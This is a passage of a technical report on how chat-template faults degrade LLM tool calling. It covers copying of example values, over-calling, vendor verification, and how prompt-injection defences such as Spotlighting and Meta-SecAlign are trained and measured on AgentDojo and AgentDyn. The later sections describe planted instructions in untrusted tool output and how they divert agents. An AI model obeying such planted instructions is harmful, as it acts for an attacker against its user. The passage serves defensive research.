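| Paris | 46 | 2 | 52 | 100 |
| Oslo | 14 | 30 | 56 | 100 |

When the example was Paris, 23% of runs asked for the weather in Paris. When the example was Oslo, 7% still asked for Paris, presumably because it is a common guess. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a copy rate of 16 percentage points for Paris, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The same calculation for Oslo gives 15% minus 1%, or 14 points. A placeholder such as `example_value` needs less correction, because a model will almost never write it unprompted.

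The model made a call in half of the runs, so dividing by calls instead of runs would double the copy rates to 32 and 28 points. Both measures are legitimate, but the per-call rate can mislead if changing the example also changes how often the model makes a call. Reporting the per-run copy rate together with the call frequency avoids this problem.

A proper test would need many requests and several tools, because 400 runs of one question are weak evidence about any other question. It should also include complete requests, such as the one about Casablanca, because copying San Francisco there means that the example has overridden the request, while copying it when the user gave no city is a bad guess. The example values should be similar in length and form, and the experimenter should keep the raw output, because a parser may discard some faulty calls before anyone counts them.

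The same test can measure the other errors with small changes. To test for errors in structure, the experimenter can compare an example containing one call with an example containing two, and count the unnecessary calls the model makes. To test for errors with defaults, the experimenter can change the schema's default from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The request has to name a unit, because if it doesn't, a model that follows the new default is correct.

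### Ways to reduce copying

Abstract placeholders make copying easy to detect. A program can reject any call that contains `example_value` and will rarely reject a valid one. But such a placeholder doesn't show the model whether a date should start with the day or the year, or whether a number needs quotation marks. In a weather tool's template, an invented town with a realistic name and country would show the format, and a call that copied it would probably fail instead of returning another city's weather. A payment tool's example should never contain a real account number.

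Several varied examples keep any single value from standing out and can show that optional fields can be left out. But they take up space in every prompt, and the model may still copy one of them. A test of this remedy has to add up the copy rates of all the example values, because the rate for each value could fall while the total stays the same. Adding examples to only some tool descriptions may also shift which tool the model chooses, so it is safer to add them to every tool.

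A template can also omit the example call. In *Issues with Tools use and Chat templates*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user posted a Llama 3.1 prompt that describes the JSON format in words. It specifies the function's name and a "dictionary of argument name and its value", and adds "Do not use variables", presumably so that the model writes actual values. This leaves no example value to copy, at least outside the tool descriptions, but the model must already have learned the syntax or infer it from the description. Llama-3.1-70B did far worse on Berkeley leaderboard tasks without a short statement of the expected format, so removing guidance can do far more harm than occasional copying. Omitting the example is safest with a model's native interface.

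Validation can catch errors that the prompt doesn't prevent. A schema check takes little compute and finds unknown functions and wrong types, such as the string "5" where a number is required. But it accepts "San Francisco" copied from an example, because that is a valid string. Catching that error requires comparing the values with the conversation, and a simple rule that every value must appear there would also reject correct defaults that the user never mentioned.

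Another language model can make this comparison, but Ma and colleagues found that such judges have a similar bias. They tested seven judges and set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. All seven accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values from the conversation, even though the schema they were given stated the default.

The judges could also favour a wrong value because it was visible. In another test, Ma and colleagues hid the source of the correct value from four judges and left a wrong value visible. The judges scored the correct value above the visible wrong one only 27% to 40% of the time. This is worrying because example values in tool descriptions are also visible. A judge might accept a copied "San Francisco" because it appears in the schema, although Ma and colleagues did not test that case.

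Their remedy is to have a separate model read the whole conversation and, without seeing the proposed value, write down the expected value and the reason for it. The judge then receives this note along with its usual input. The four judges accepted 73% to 88% of the correct defaults when the note confirmed that a default applied. This method requires an extra model call, and judges that rely on the note could repeat its mistakes.

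If the value is missing, the easiest remedy may be to let the model ask for it. A template could replace the rule that required parameters must be specified with an instruction to ask the user for any value that isn't in the conversation and has no default in the schema. The model would then ask more questions, some of them unnecessary, and score lower on benchmarks that require a call every time. An agent that runs unattended has no user to ask, so it would have to stop or report the missing value.

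## Reports of template faults in deployed models

Unlike experimenters, people who run models in live applications start from bad behaviour and look for its cause. Their evidence comes from discussion threads, code changes and debugging reports. If repairing a suspected fault corrects the behaviour, that is good evidence that the fault was the cause. But such reports can't show how common template faults are, because people mostly write up failures they noticed in popular models, and nobody counts the deployments that work.

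### Llama 3.1 to 3.3: a call for every question

Disputes about Llama's template began with Llama 3.1. In *Update for correct tool use system prompt*, a Hugging Face discussion, users doubted that the system prompt in the published template was correct. One also objected that the template put the tool schemas in the user's message, and asked to have them in the system prompt. The template's author replied that a decision was coming. Meta's documentation allows either position, so the placement was not itself an error.

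Meta published conflicting guidance on its templates. In *LangChain and Ollama Make Building Local Tool Calling Agents Easy*, Schwartz points to three different templates for Llama 3.1, on Meta's website, in its code repository and on the model's Hugging Face page. A Meta employee had said the repository's version was correct. In *Is the chat template correct?*, valstu pointed out that Llama 3.2's documentation showed calls as a Python-style list, while the published template asked for JSON. valstu was preparing training data and needed to know which format to teach. A member of Meta's Llama organisation answered that tool calling worked but was "very sensitive to the chat template", and that changes were being tested.

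The complaint that came up most often was that the models called a tool nearly every time one was available. The wording of the JSON template makes this unsurprising. It includes the instruction "please respond with a JSON for a function call" and mentions no alternative, so a model that follows it literally will answer "Hello" with a call. ejschwartz, in *Chat template is not consistent with documentation?*, reported the problem for Llama 3.2. (This is probably the same Schwartz, so the reports are not all independent.)

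*Improve chat template for function calling* proposed a new template with an instruction to answer in natural language in most cases. Its author reported, without figures, that the model did so more often but still sometimes called functions that did not exist. The proposed code prints the new instruction only if the developer moves the tools to the system message. By default the tools stay in the user's message, so anyone who installed the new template without changing that setting would still have sent the model the old request for a function call.

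Some faults in the template were easy to notice. For example, the template reads the arguments of a past call from a field named "arguments" but writes them into the prompt under "parameters", the name the model also uses. If a developer copies the model's JSON into the message history, the "arguments" field is missing and the template stops with an error. In *TypeError*, ztgeng reports running into this error while following a tutorial. Over-calling produces no error message, so a developer may mistake it for a weakness of the model.

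#### Meta's new prompt

Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models, had a similar problem in a separate default prompt for Llama 3.2 and 3.3. The prompt included the sentence "you will need to make one or more function/tool calls". In February 2025, a code change replaced this with "you may or may not need to make one function/tool call" and added an instruction to use functions only when required. The change also deleted the instruction to point out missing parameters, although that instruction might have discouraged the model from inventing or copying values for them.

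The developer tested both prompts with Llama-3.3-70B on 20 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. Recall in the table measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer.

| Measure | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4 of 20 (0.20) | 5 of 20 (0.25) |
| Average recall | 0.375 | 0.609 |
| Tool calls in total | 70 | 39 |
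| Questions that used all five permitted calls | 11 | 3 |

The sample is tiny, so the gain in accuracy, a single question, could easily be chance. The gain in recall comes from one run of each prompt. The drop in calls is more convincing. If both sets of results list the questions in the same order, the model made fewer calls with the new prompt on 11 questions, more on one, and the same number on eight. The limit of five calls may also have stopped the model from answering some questions with the old prompt, because without a limit it sometimes kept calling tools indefinitely. Llama-3.2-3B did equally badly with both prompts.

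The test showed less repetition, but it did not show whether the model could avoid unnecessary tool calls, which was the users' main complaint. HotpotQA questions normally require a search, and the model called a tool on all 20 of them under both prompts. The model apparently still made unnecessary calls, because in April ehhuang (2025) revised the default prompt again in *feat* after a user reported that an agent had called a tool in response to "Hello". Performance on 100 HotpotQA questions stayed about the same. Another revision, Llama Stack's *fix*, was meant to stop the model from writing calls that the parser could not read.

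#### Llama 3.2 agents under Ollama

Schwartz tested over-calling by running Llama-3.2-3B under Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, with one invented tool, `foobar`, which adds 2 to a number. In 100 runs of each test, he checked whether the model used the tool when asked to, whether it left the tool alone when given a greeting and a subtraction problem, whether it could still solve that problem with the tool available, and whether it answered the greeting normally. The score is the sum of the four success rates, so the maximum is 4.

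He first suspected *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. The 4-bit version scored 1.56 and the 16-bit version 1.39, so quantization did not explain the failures. Changing the template made a much larger difference:

| Template | Uses tool when asked | Avoids needless calls | Still solves the subtraction | Answers the greeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
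| Ollama's default | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 1.61 |
| Meta's repository version for Llama 3.1 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's rewording of Meta's version | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 3.66 |

The model could call the tool under all three templates, but under the first two it usually made needless calls as well. The third template differs only slightly in wording from the second, mainly by adding an instruction to use a function "if and only if" the question is relevant to it. With that instruction, the model avoided needless calls in 99% of runs, up from 15%. Schwartz wrote the instruction after watching the model fail on the same greeting and subtraction problem used in the test, so the 3.66 figure probably overstates how well the model would do on other requests.

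Ollama's default template came from the version on Meta's website. Ollama's parser did not support Python-style lists, so it could not use Llama 3.2's own format. Schwartz also describes smaller faults he found over several days of debugging. Ollama rebuilds each past call from the parsed values instead of keeping the model's original text, and the rebuilt call lacked the reserved token that should come before it. The model had trouble writing its final answer until he put the token back. In one version, an extra line break caused a "notable decrease" in performance, but he gives no figure.

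### Kimi K2 on vLLM

The debugging of Kimi K2 gives clearer evidence because it includes a reference system, a mechanism for each fault and a count of tool calls before and after the repairs. For vLLM's report, an engineer sent about 4,000 test requests to the model on vLLM and compared the results with those from Moonshot AI's own service. The official service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid under the tools' schemas. The model on vLLM made 248, of which 218 were valid.

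#### The missing start of the assistant's turn

Many requests that should have produced a function call produced plain text instead. To find out why, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM with the model's own template function, then sent the finished string to a part of vLLM that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault must have been in how vLLM prepared the prompt.

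When Kimi K2 ran on vLLM, the prompt ended after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's message, so the model continued the text instead of starting a reply. Kimi K2's template function adds this marker if it receives a setting called `add_generation_prompt`, but the function did not list the setting by name and accepted it only through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a function lists by name, so it dropped this one without a warning.

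Moonshot AI fixed this by naming the setting explicitly in the model's published files. The engineer also proposed changing vLLM to pass on the standard template settings even when a function accepts them only through the catch-all.

#### An empty message that became text

The second fault occurred in conversations that already contained a tool call. When an assistant message contains only a tool call, the application stores the message's content as an empty string. vLLM converted that string into its standard internal form, a list with one empty text item. Kimi K2's template was written for a string, so it printed the list, including its brackets and field names, into the prompt just before the earlier tool call. Moonshot AI changed the template to check the content's type and handle both strings and lists.

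#### Call ids in the history

The third fault involved calls that were correct except for the id, which in Kimi K2's format also carries the tool's name:

```
Expected id:  functions.search:2
Model's id:   search:2
```

vLLM's parser split the id at the full stop to find the name. Without a full stop, the code raised an error and vLLM discarded the whole call, even if the model had chosen the right tool and written valid arguments.

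According to Moonshot AI's engineers, such ids often result from the conversation history. Past calls are part of the prompt, so their ids serve as examples for the next one. For instance, if the history includes a call from another system with the id `search:0`, Kimi K2 may write `search:2`, even though it learned a different pattern in training. This is the same tendency to copy from the prompt, but the example comes from the history instead of the template.

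Moonshot AI's own service avoids the problem by renaming every past id to the standard format before the model receives the conversation. The engineer recommended that other providers do the same and proposed a more tolerant parser. The first two repairs had already made malformed ids less common, apparently because the model follows its format better when the rest of the prompt is correct.

#### What the repairs changed

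The table compares the official service with vLLM before and after Moonshot AI updated the model's files.

| System | Tool calls | Invalid calls | Successful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| vLLM before the repairs | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM after the repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

The text of vLLM's report gives slightly different final figures, 971 successful calls and 316 invalid ones, perhaps from another run. By either set of figures, successful calls rose more than fourfold without any change to the weights. The report gives no count after each repair, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fixing each of the three faults. The test that bypassed vLLM's template handling doesn't isolate the effect of the first fault, because it probably avoided the second as well.

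The share of invalid calls doubled, from 12% to 24%. The model was making far more calls, and some were to tools that were not in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared only in the conversation history. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The official service's perfect record was therefore partly due to software that was not included with the downloadable weights.

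### Moonshot AI's vendor verifiers

The test requests came from the K2 Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot AI published so that customers could compare the companies selling access to Kimi K2. Moonshot AI reported in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that the model's performance was inconsistent across providers and that customers had no easy way to check it.

The K2 Vendor Verifier sends recorded conversations, including their tool definitions, to a provider's service and compares each response with that of Moonshot AI's official service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a version with 2,000 conversations, half of the original set. In its sample conversation, the official service answered without calling a tool, although search tools were available, so a provider whose model searched would score lower.

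The main score treats the official service's decision to call or not to call as the correct one:

```
precision = requests where both call ÷ requests where the provider calls
recall    = requests where both call ÷ requests where the official service calls
F1        = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
```

Before the repairs, Kimi K2's F1 on vLLM would have been at most about 0.32 even if all 248 calls had matched the official decisions. After the repairs, its precision was 82% and its recall 85%, for an F1 of about 0.84. EvalScope's threshold for an acceptable provider is about 0.73. A second score, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose arguments fit the tool's schema.

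*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites results from the verifier in which some providers fell short of that threshold, with only 61% to 72% similarity to the official service. These figures measure agreement about when to call a function, not whether the call is correct. A provider's model can lose points for a sensible call that the official service did not make, while a call for the weather in the wrong city passes both checks.

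#### The 2026 successor

Moonshot AI released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking, many of them caused by wrong sampling settings rather than the template. Moonshot AI began enforcing two of the settings in its own service and checking that applications pass the model's earlier reasoning back correctly. It still found wide differences between scores on its service and on other providers'.

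The new verifier has six parts. The first checks that a provider enforces the required settings, and the provider must pass it before continuing. The next two test image input. The fourth uses competition mathematics problems that require long answers, which can expose memory faults and losses from quantization that short tests miss. The fifth is the tool-call comparison from the old verifier. The last is a full programming test, which Moonshot AI has not released because it depends on a special test environment. The evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI also planned a public leaderboard and began giving providers early access to models so they could find faults before customers did.

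Fireworks, which sells access to Kimi K2.5, reports in *The Benchmark Gap* that some applications stored the reasoning field of past messages as null (no value), which the template printed into the prompt as a word. The model then sometimes referred to "none" in its answers and called tools less reliably. This closely resembles the Kimi K2 fault in which an empty message became text. Fireworks now removes empty reasoning fields before it builds the prompt.

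Another fault looked much the same to users but had a different cause. In roughly 1% of requests that required a tool, the model ended its output mid-reasoning, before making the call. Fireworks fixed this by blocking the end token during reasoning. It reports that its service now matches the official one on the verifier, but it has a commercial interest in that result. It also recommends testing multi-turn conversations, since most of the failures it found did not show up in single exchanges.

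### Telling template faults from other changes

In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis found similar differences between providers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports scores from 36.7% to 93.3% on the AIME mathematics competition. The lowest score came from a company that specialises in compressing models, so it probably was not serving the original weights. The other providers scored at least 80%.

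Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because it ran an older version of vLLM that did not apply the reasoning effort setting, so the model used medium effort when the test called for high effort. After an update, Azure scored 93.3%. As in the Kimi K2 case, fixing the problem showed what had caused it, but here the serving software had dropped a setting, and the template may have been fine.

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* describes a short test that providers can run themselves. The test sends requests that need a tool and checks both the choice of tool and the structure of the response. Providers should return no invalid responses and score above 90% both on the share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts and on the share solved in every attempt. OpenAI says that passing doesn't guarantee full accuracy and recommends running ordinary benchmarks as well. It also notes that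 gpt-oss can call tools in the middle of its reasoning, so results may be worse if a provider doesn't return that reasoning for use in the next prompt.

To someone testing a deployed model, a template difference can look like heavy quantization. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five providers of Llama-3.1-8B, with settings that make the model always pick its most probable token. They then ran the providers' answers through a trusted copy of the model and measured how far each token was from the copy's own choice. Two providers were close to what they advertised, one near the 16-bit reference and the other near an 8-bit version. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older Llama template with an older system prompt. The researchers think this likely explains much of the difference for those two, though they did not rerun the test with matching templates.

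Quantization may also be detectable in some cases. *KBF* (2026) compared five providers that served GLM-4.7 at 8-bit or 4-bit precision with a full-precision reference, and could distinguish three of them from the reference by their answers to factual questions. One of the three results (p = 0.035) would not be significant after correcting for testing five providers. The comparison also doesn't rule out differences in the providers' templates.

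*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing output text can show that a service deviates from a reference, but not which component changed or whether the change was deliberate. An honest provider may use the right weights and still differ in how it tokenizes or batches requests. A dishonest one could recognise the prompts of a public test and handle only those with care, which would also defeat a fixed test such as the vendor verifier's. The paper's method compares ordinary text generation, so a provider could pass it and still fail at tool calls.

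*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a survey of providers. The researchers used late-2025 data from a commercial service that routes requests to open-weight models, and several of them work for the company behind the service. Providers of the same model differed in speed, maximum prompt length and supported interfaces. Some also reported failed requests as successes, returning an empty response or an error message that an application might mistake for a bad answer from the model. Li and colleagues did not count template faults, and they warn that a shared model name doesn't prove that two providers serve the same weights.

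Someone who runs the model can check for a template fault by comparing the prompt's token ids with those from a reference system. If they match, the prompt is not at fault. Customers of a hosted service usually can't see the ids, but they can often see how many tokens they pay for. *Forty Questions* (2026) used token counts to investigate a Kimi K2.5 service that had billed 19 more tokens than expected and answered like the older Kimi K2. The surplus fell to one token when the request included its own system prompt, so the provider had evidently been adding a default prompt. The service still answered like Kimi K2, but so did other providers' Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off. The provider might therefore have turned off reasoning or served the older model under the new name, and the answers were consistent with both explanations.

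## Tests of defences that rely on the prompt format

A template fault can weaken a model's security as well as its tool calls, because several defences against prompt injection depend on where the template places third-party text. A *format-dependent defence* puts such text, for example the weather report for Casablanca, in its own slot and relies on the model to use it as information without obeying any instruction planted in it.

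Setting this up takes four steps. First, the application identifies untrusted text. The template then places that text between markers. Next, the software removes any copies of the markers from the text, so that it can't end the marked section early and be read as a message from the user. Finally, the developer tells or trains the model not to follow instructions between the markers. This last step is important because planted text can still imitate a new message after the copied markers are removed.

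Most research assumes that the agent already knows which parts of its input to trust. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in its problem definition. It excludes cases in which the agent would have to judge trust from context, or in which it should follow an instruction in the data. An email from a stranger clearly belongs in the slot for untrusted data, but a shop's request to enter a confirmation code is harder to place.

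### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

*Spotlighting*, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. The software puts special delimiters around every tool result, with an explanation of them in the prompt. In the version included in AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, the system message includes a notice that a symbol made of two angle brackets will come before each tool output.

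In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a newer benchmark built on AgentDojo's software. It has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attacked cases. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each requires the agent to act on at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to verify an account with an emailed code, so an agent whose defence discards every outside instruction will not complete the tasks.

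| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, Spotlighting | Utility, no defence | Utility, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 27.6% | 53.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 16.9% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 3.8% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 14.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Spotlighting helped Claude most, while GPT-4o still carried out the attacker's goal in more than a quarter of cases. The small rise for Llama could be chance. Li and colleagues conclude that Spotlighting preserves utility. That holds for these four models, but in their full results Kimi K2.5 completed 72% of the tasks without the delimiters and 37% with them. Adding delimiters is itself a change of prompt format, and it apparently lowers performance for at least one model.

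### Training the model to respect the slot

StruQ, an early defence that relies on training, adds a new message type for untrusted data. It fine-tunes the model on examples in which this data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. The *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, uses existing roles instead. It trains the model to prioritise some roles over others, so that a user's request outranks anything in a tool result.

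Chen and colleagues point out in their work on Meta-SecAlign that using the tool role as the slot has a practical drawback. OpenAI and Google place the boundary between the user's message and tool results, so a developer who wants the same protection for a pasted document has to create a dummy tool that returns it. An earlier version of the paper reports how this affects the quality of ordinary answers, measured as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

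| Model | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.3% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, then Meta-SecAlign | 44.2% | 44.7% |

The closed models lost between 6 and 24 points. But only 208 of the benchmark's 805 tasks contain any separate data. For those tasks alone to explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop, the model would have had to go from winning nearly all of them to losing nearly all of them. The protected setup probably also worsened answers to requests without separate data, perhaps because an irrelevant tool was present.

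Meta-SecAlign avoids the dummy tool by adding a role called `input` to Llama's template. The user's request stays in the user message, and the untrusted text follows in an input message with its own header. The software repeatedly deletes Llama's reserved markers from that text until none remain. In *Meta-SecAlign-8B*, the model card for the smaller of the two released models, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tell developers to format conversations with the supplied template, which also drops a default system prompt found in Llama's own. A developer who loads the weights but leaves the untrusted text in the user message gets no protection, because the model was trained to follow instructions in that role.

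#### Preference training

SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, replaced StruQ's single correct answer with a pair of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. Meta-SecAlign builds its pairs in the same way. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data is the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the answer to avoid is about yoga. The training set has 19,157 pairs, all from a public collection of general instructions, and it contains no tool calls.

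The model learns from them by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimises this loss:

```
loss = −log σ( β × [ log π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)
                   − log π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )
```

*x* is the prompt with the planted instruction, *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* is the one to avoid. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original, undefended model gives it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off.

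The loss falls as the model makes the answer to the user more likely than it was at the start of training, and the answer to the attacker less likely. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Once the bracket reaches 40, the loss is about 0.02 and the pair has almost no further effect on training. A value of 40 is not extreme, because the probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities.

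### Learning position instead of role

The DPO loss has no term for message roles, so any rule that identifies the planted instruction in the training examples can lower it. If that instruction always comes at the end of the input message, "ignore the last instruction in the prompt" lowers the loss as well as "ignore instructions in the input message".

Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, when trained with injections only at the end, learned to ignore the last instruction in the prompt even when it came from the user. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. No tool has run at that point, so the prompt contains no untrusted text and the user's request is the last instruction. The model ignored the request and returned an empty message.

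To fix this, they varied the position of the planted instruction, putting it at the end of the data in 45% of examples and at the start in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the data imitates a finished answer followed by a new request, which works only at the end of the data. The table compares the two training sets, which use the same kind of answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SEP is a set of about 9,000 general tasks, each with a planted instruction.

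| Measure | Undefended | Injections at the end | Injections at start or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 91.3% | 76.6% | 89.5% |
| AgentDojo utility | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo utility under attack | 43.4% | 14.9% | 79.5% |
| AgentDojo ASR | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| SEP ASR | 99.7% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

By ASR alone, the model that had learned the wrong rule seems at least as secure as the other. But it does worse on IFEval and AgentDojo utility, where it had to follow trusted instructions.

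Varying the position of the injections was not enough. The original SecAlign recipe took its training answers from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, whereas Meta-SecAlign uses answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote before the defensive training. An ablation in the earlier version of the paper tested the two changes separately. AgentDojo utility was 6.2% with the old answers and injections at the end, 15.5% with either change alone, and 77.3% with the full recipe. Position therefore explains the empty messages well, but the model also needed training answers close to its own style before it could act as an agent.

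A model that has seen planted instructions at the start and end of a text might still obey one in the middle. To test this, Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to insert 2 to 10 versions of the same simple instruction into the body of each of about 11,000 news articles, worded to fit the surrounding text. Llama-3.3-70B obeyed in 52.9% of cases and Meta-SecAlign in none. The instruction was always to print one fixed phrase, so the test covers many positions but only one kind of attack.

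The training also did not prevent the model from treating instructions as text to edit. When asked to concisely rewrite each of 804 imperative sentences supplied as data, Meta-SecAlign produced a correct paraphrase 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. These results are consistent with the model having learned to use the input role, but they cannot show how much of the effect comes from the marker and how much from the content of the message. Separating the two requires experiments on the markers themselves.

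### Why a low ASR can mean broken tool calls

On AgentDojo, the original SecAlign recipe gave Llama-3.3-70B an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% and a utility of 6.2%, or 6 of 97 user tasks. Because the model completed so few tasks, the 0% ASR is very weak evidence that it resists attacks. A larger sample would not help, since the 95% confidence interval for the ASR, based on 949 attacked cases, is already only 0 to 0.4%.

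The dependence is easy to write down if we assume that an attack needs an executable tool call to succeed:

```
ASR = share of runs with an executable call × share of those that are diverted
```

In an invented example, an attacker targets 100 runs. Because the template is faulty, only 40 runs produce a call that the parser can execute, and the attacker diverts half of them, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. After an engineer repairs the template, 90 runs produce executable calls. The attacker still diverts half, so ASR rises to 45%, although the model is as resistant as before.

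If the engineer also adds a defence that halves the diverted share to 25%, ASR becomes 22.5%. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would conclude that the changes had made the agent slightly less secure. In practice, the repair could also change the diverted share, because the runs it fixes may be easier or harder to divert than the rest.

Meta-SecAlign's result is more convincing than SecAlign's because its utility under attack rose from 43.4% to 79.5% while ASR fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Broken calls can't explain the fall in ASR, because the agent completed more tasks. An agent that makes more working calls could also carry out more injected instructions, so the model's resistance to this attack probably improved by more than the two ASR figures suggest.

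Undefended Llama had an attack success rate of 14.7% on AgentDojo, but it followed 99.7% of planted instructions on SEP. Answering in text is enough on SEP, whereas AgentDojo's attacker goals require working tool calls. The prompts also differed, because Chen and colleagues used a "sandwich" prompt for AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request after each tool result. Without it, the attack success rate was 23.0% for Llama and 2.3% for Meta-SecAlign.

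AgentDyn reports an even clearer case of a meaningless 0% attack success rate (ASR). CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, had 0% ASR with all four main models. It also had 0% utility, because its program can't adapt to tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds.

### The Llama-3.3-70B anomaly

With no attacks present, Meta-SecAlign completed 82 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and the undefended Llama-3.3-70B completed 58, although defensive training normally reduces utility slightly. The 95% confidence intervals, 76% to 91% and 49% to 70%, do not overlap. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and context limit.

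Training did not improve the model in general. Its scores on knowledge tests and IFEval fell slightly, and its utility on WASP, a web-navigation benchmark, fell from 62.2% to 59.5%. The training pairs contained no tool calls for it to learn from. In the logs, the gain was associated with fewer missing and repeated calls, but the researchers say the reason is unclear. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout showed no such gain.

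#### A template cause is possible

A fault in the prompt format would produce these symptoms. But both models were given the same template, so it could explain the gap between them only if undefended Llama handled this format badly and the training happened to make it more tolerant.

One possible cause is the `input` role. If the undefended model also received tool results in that role, they came under a header that Meta presumably never used in post-training. The model might then fail to treat a result as the answer to its own call, and call again. Meta-SecAlign, by contrast, was trained with the role in every example. Another possible cause is the call syntax. The example output in the paper uses Llama's function tag, one of several formats Meta has documented, and the model may have been more reliable with another.

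The idea has some support. The researchers kept Llama's default system prompt only for AgentDojo, because it significantly improved utility there, so this model's tool use evidently depends on details of the prompt. Users of earlier Llama releases had the same experience. However, the `input` role was presumably unfamiliar to Qwen and Llama 4 Scout too, and training did not raise their scores. The hypothesis therefore holds only if something specific to Llama-3.3-70B is also involved.

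#### What AgentDyn adds

Li and colleagues found an even wider gap on AgentDyn. Without attacks, Llama-3.3-70B completed 10% of tasks (6 tasks) and Meta-SecAlign completed 55% (33 tasks). So the difference isn't limited to AgentDojo's tasks, but this comparison is weaker unless both models received the same tool prompt.

The public documentation does not establish that they did. The README for *AgentDyn*, the benchmark by Li, Wen and colleagues, gives instructions for running Llama and Qwen through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. It does not list Meta-SecAlign as a model or as a defence. Meta-SecAlign needs its own template, so the researchers may well have run it separately, using different software to write the tool definitions into the prompt. Even a record of the messages can't settle this, because the software adds the tool definitions later. In published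 AgentDojo samples, the two models' system messages are identical but contain no tool definitions.

Two other open models also did badly on AgentDyn. Qwen3-235B completed 23% of tasks and Qwen3-Coder 18%, far below GPT-4o-mini's 47%, but Kimi K2.5 completed 72%, level with the best closed model. Long tasks may be hard for the weaker models, but a coding model built for tool use should not trail GPT-4o-mini by this much. It is reasonable to suspect that a formatting problem at the hosting companies lowered the scores of Llama and both Qwen models, but this is unconfirmed.

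The low utility also distorts the security comparison. ASR was 11.9% for Llama and 9.0% for Meta-SecAlign, but under attack Llama completed only 6% of user tasks, while Meta-SecAlign completed 53%. Llama carried out about two attacker goals for every user task it finished, and Meta-SecAlign about one for every six. This ratio is crude because the attacker's goals are deliberately simpler than the user's tasks, but it suggests that the defence improved security by more than the small difference in ASR indicates.

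#### A test that would settle it

The direct test is to run both models on the same 97 tasks under several templates, on the same serving software. The templates should vary one thing at a time:

- the role that holds tool results, either `input` or Llama's own `ipython`
- the call syntax, either the function tag or JSON
- the default system prompt, present or absent

The experimenter should save the token ids and the raw output, and sort each failure into no call, a call the parser rejected, a repeated call, or a wrong choice. If some template brings the undefended model to around 80% while Meta-SecAlign's score stays the same, the original format caused the gap. If the gap remains under every template, the training changed something else about the model.

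Meta-SecAlign was trained to use the `input` role and to ignore instructions planted there at the same time. To separate the two effects, a third model could be trained on the same requests and data in the `input` role, with the same self-written answers but no planted instructions. If this model also gained 20 points or more on AgentDojo, familiarity with the role or further training on its own answers would be enough to explain the improvement.

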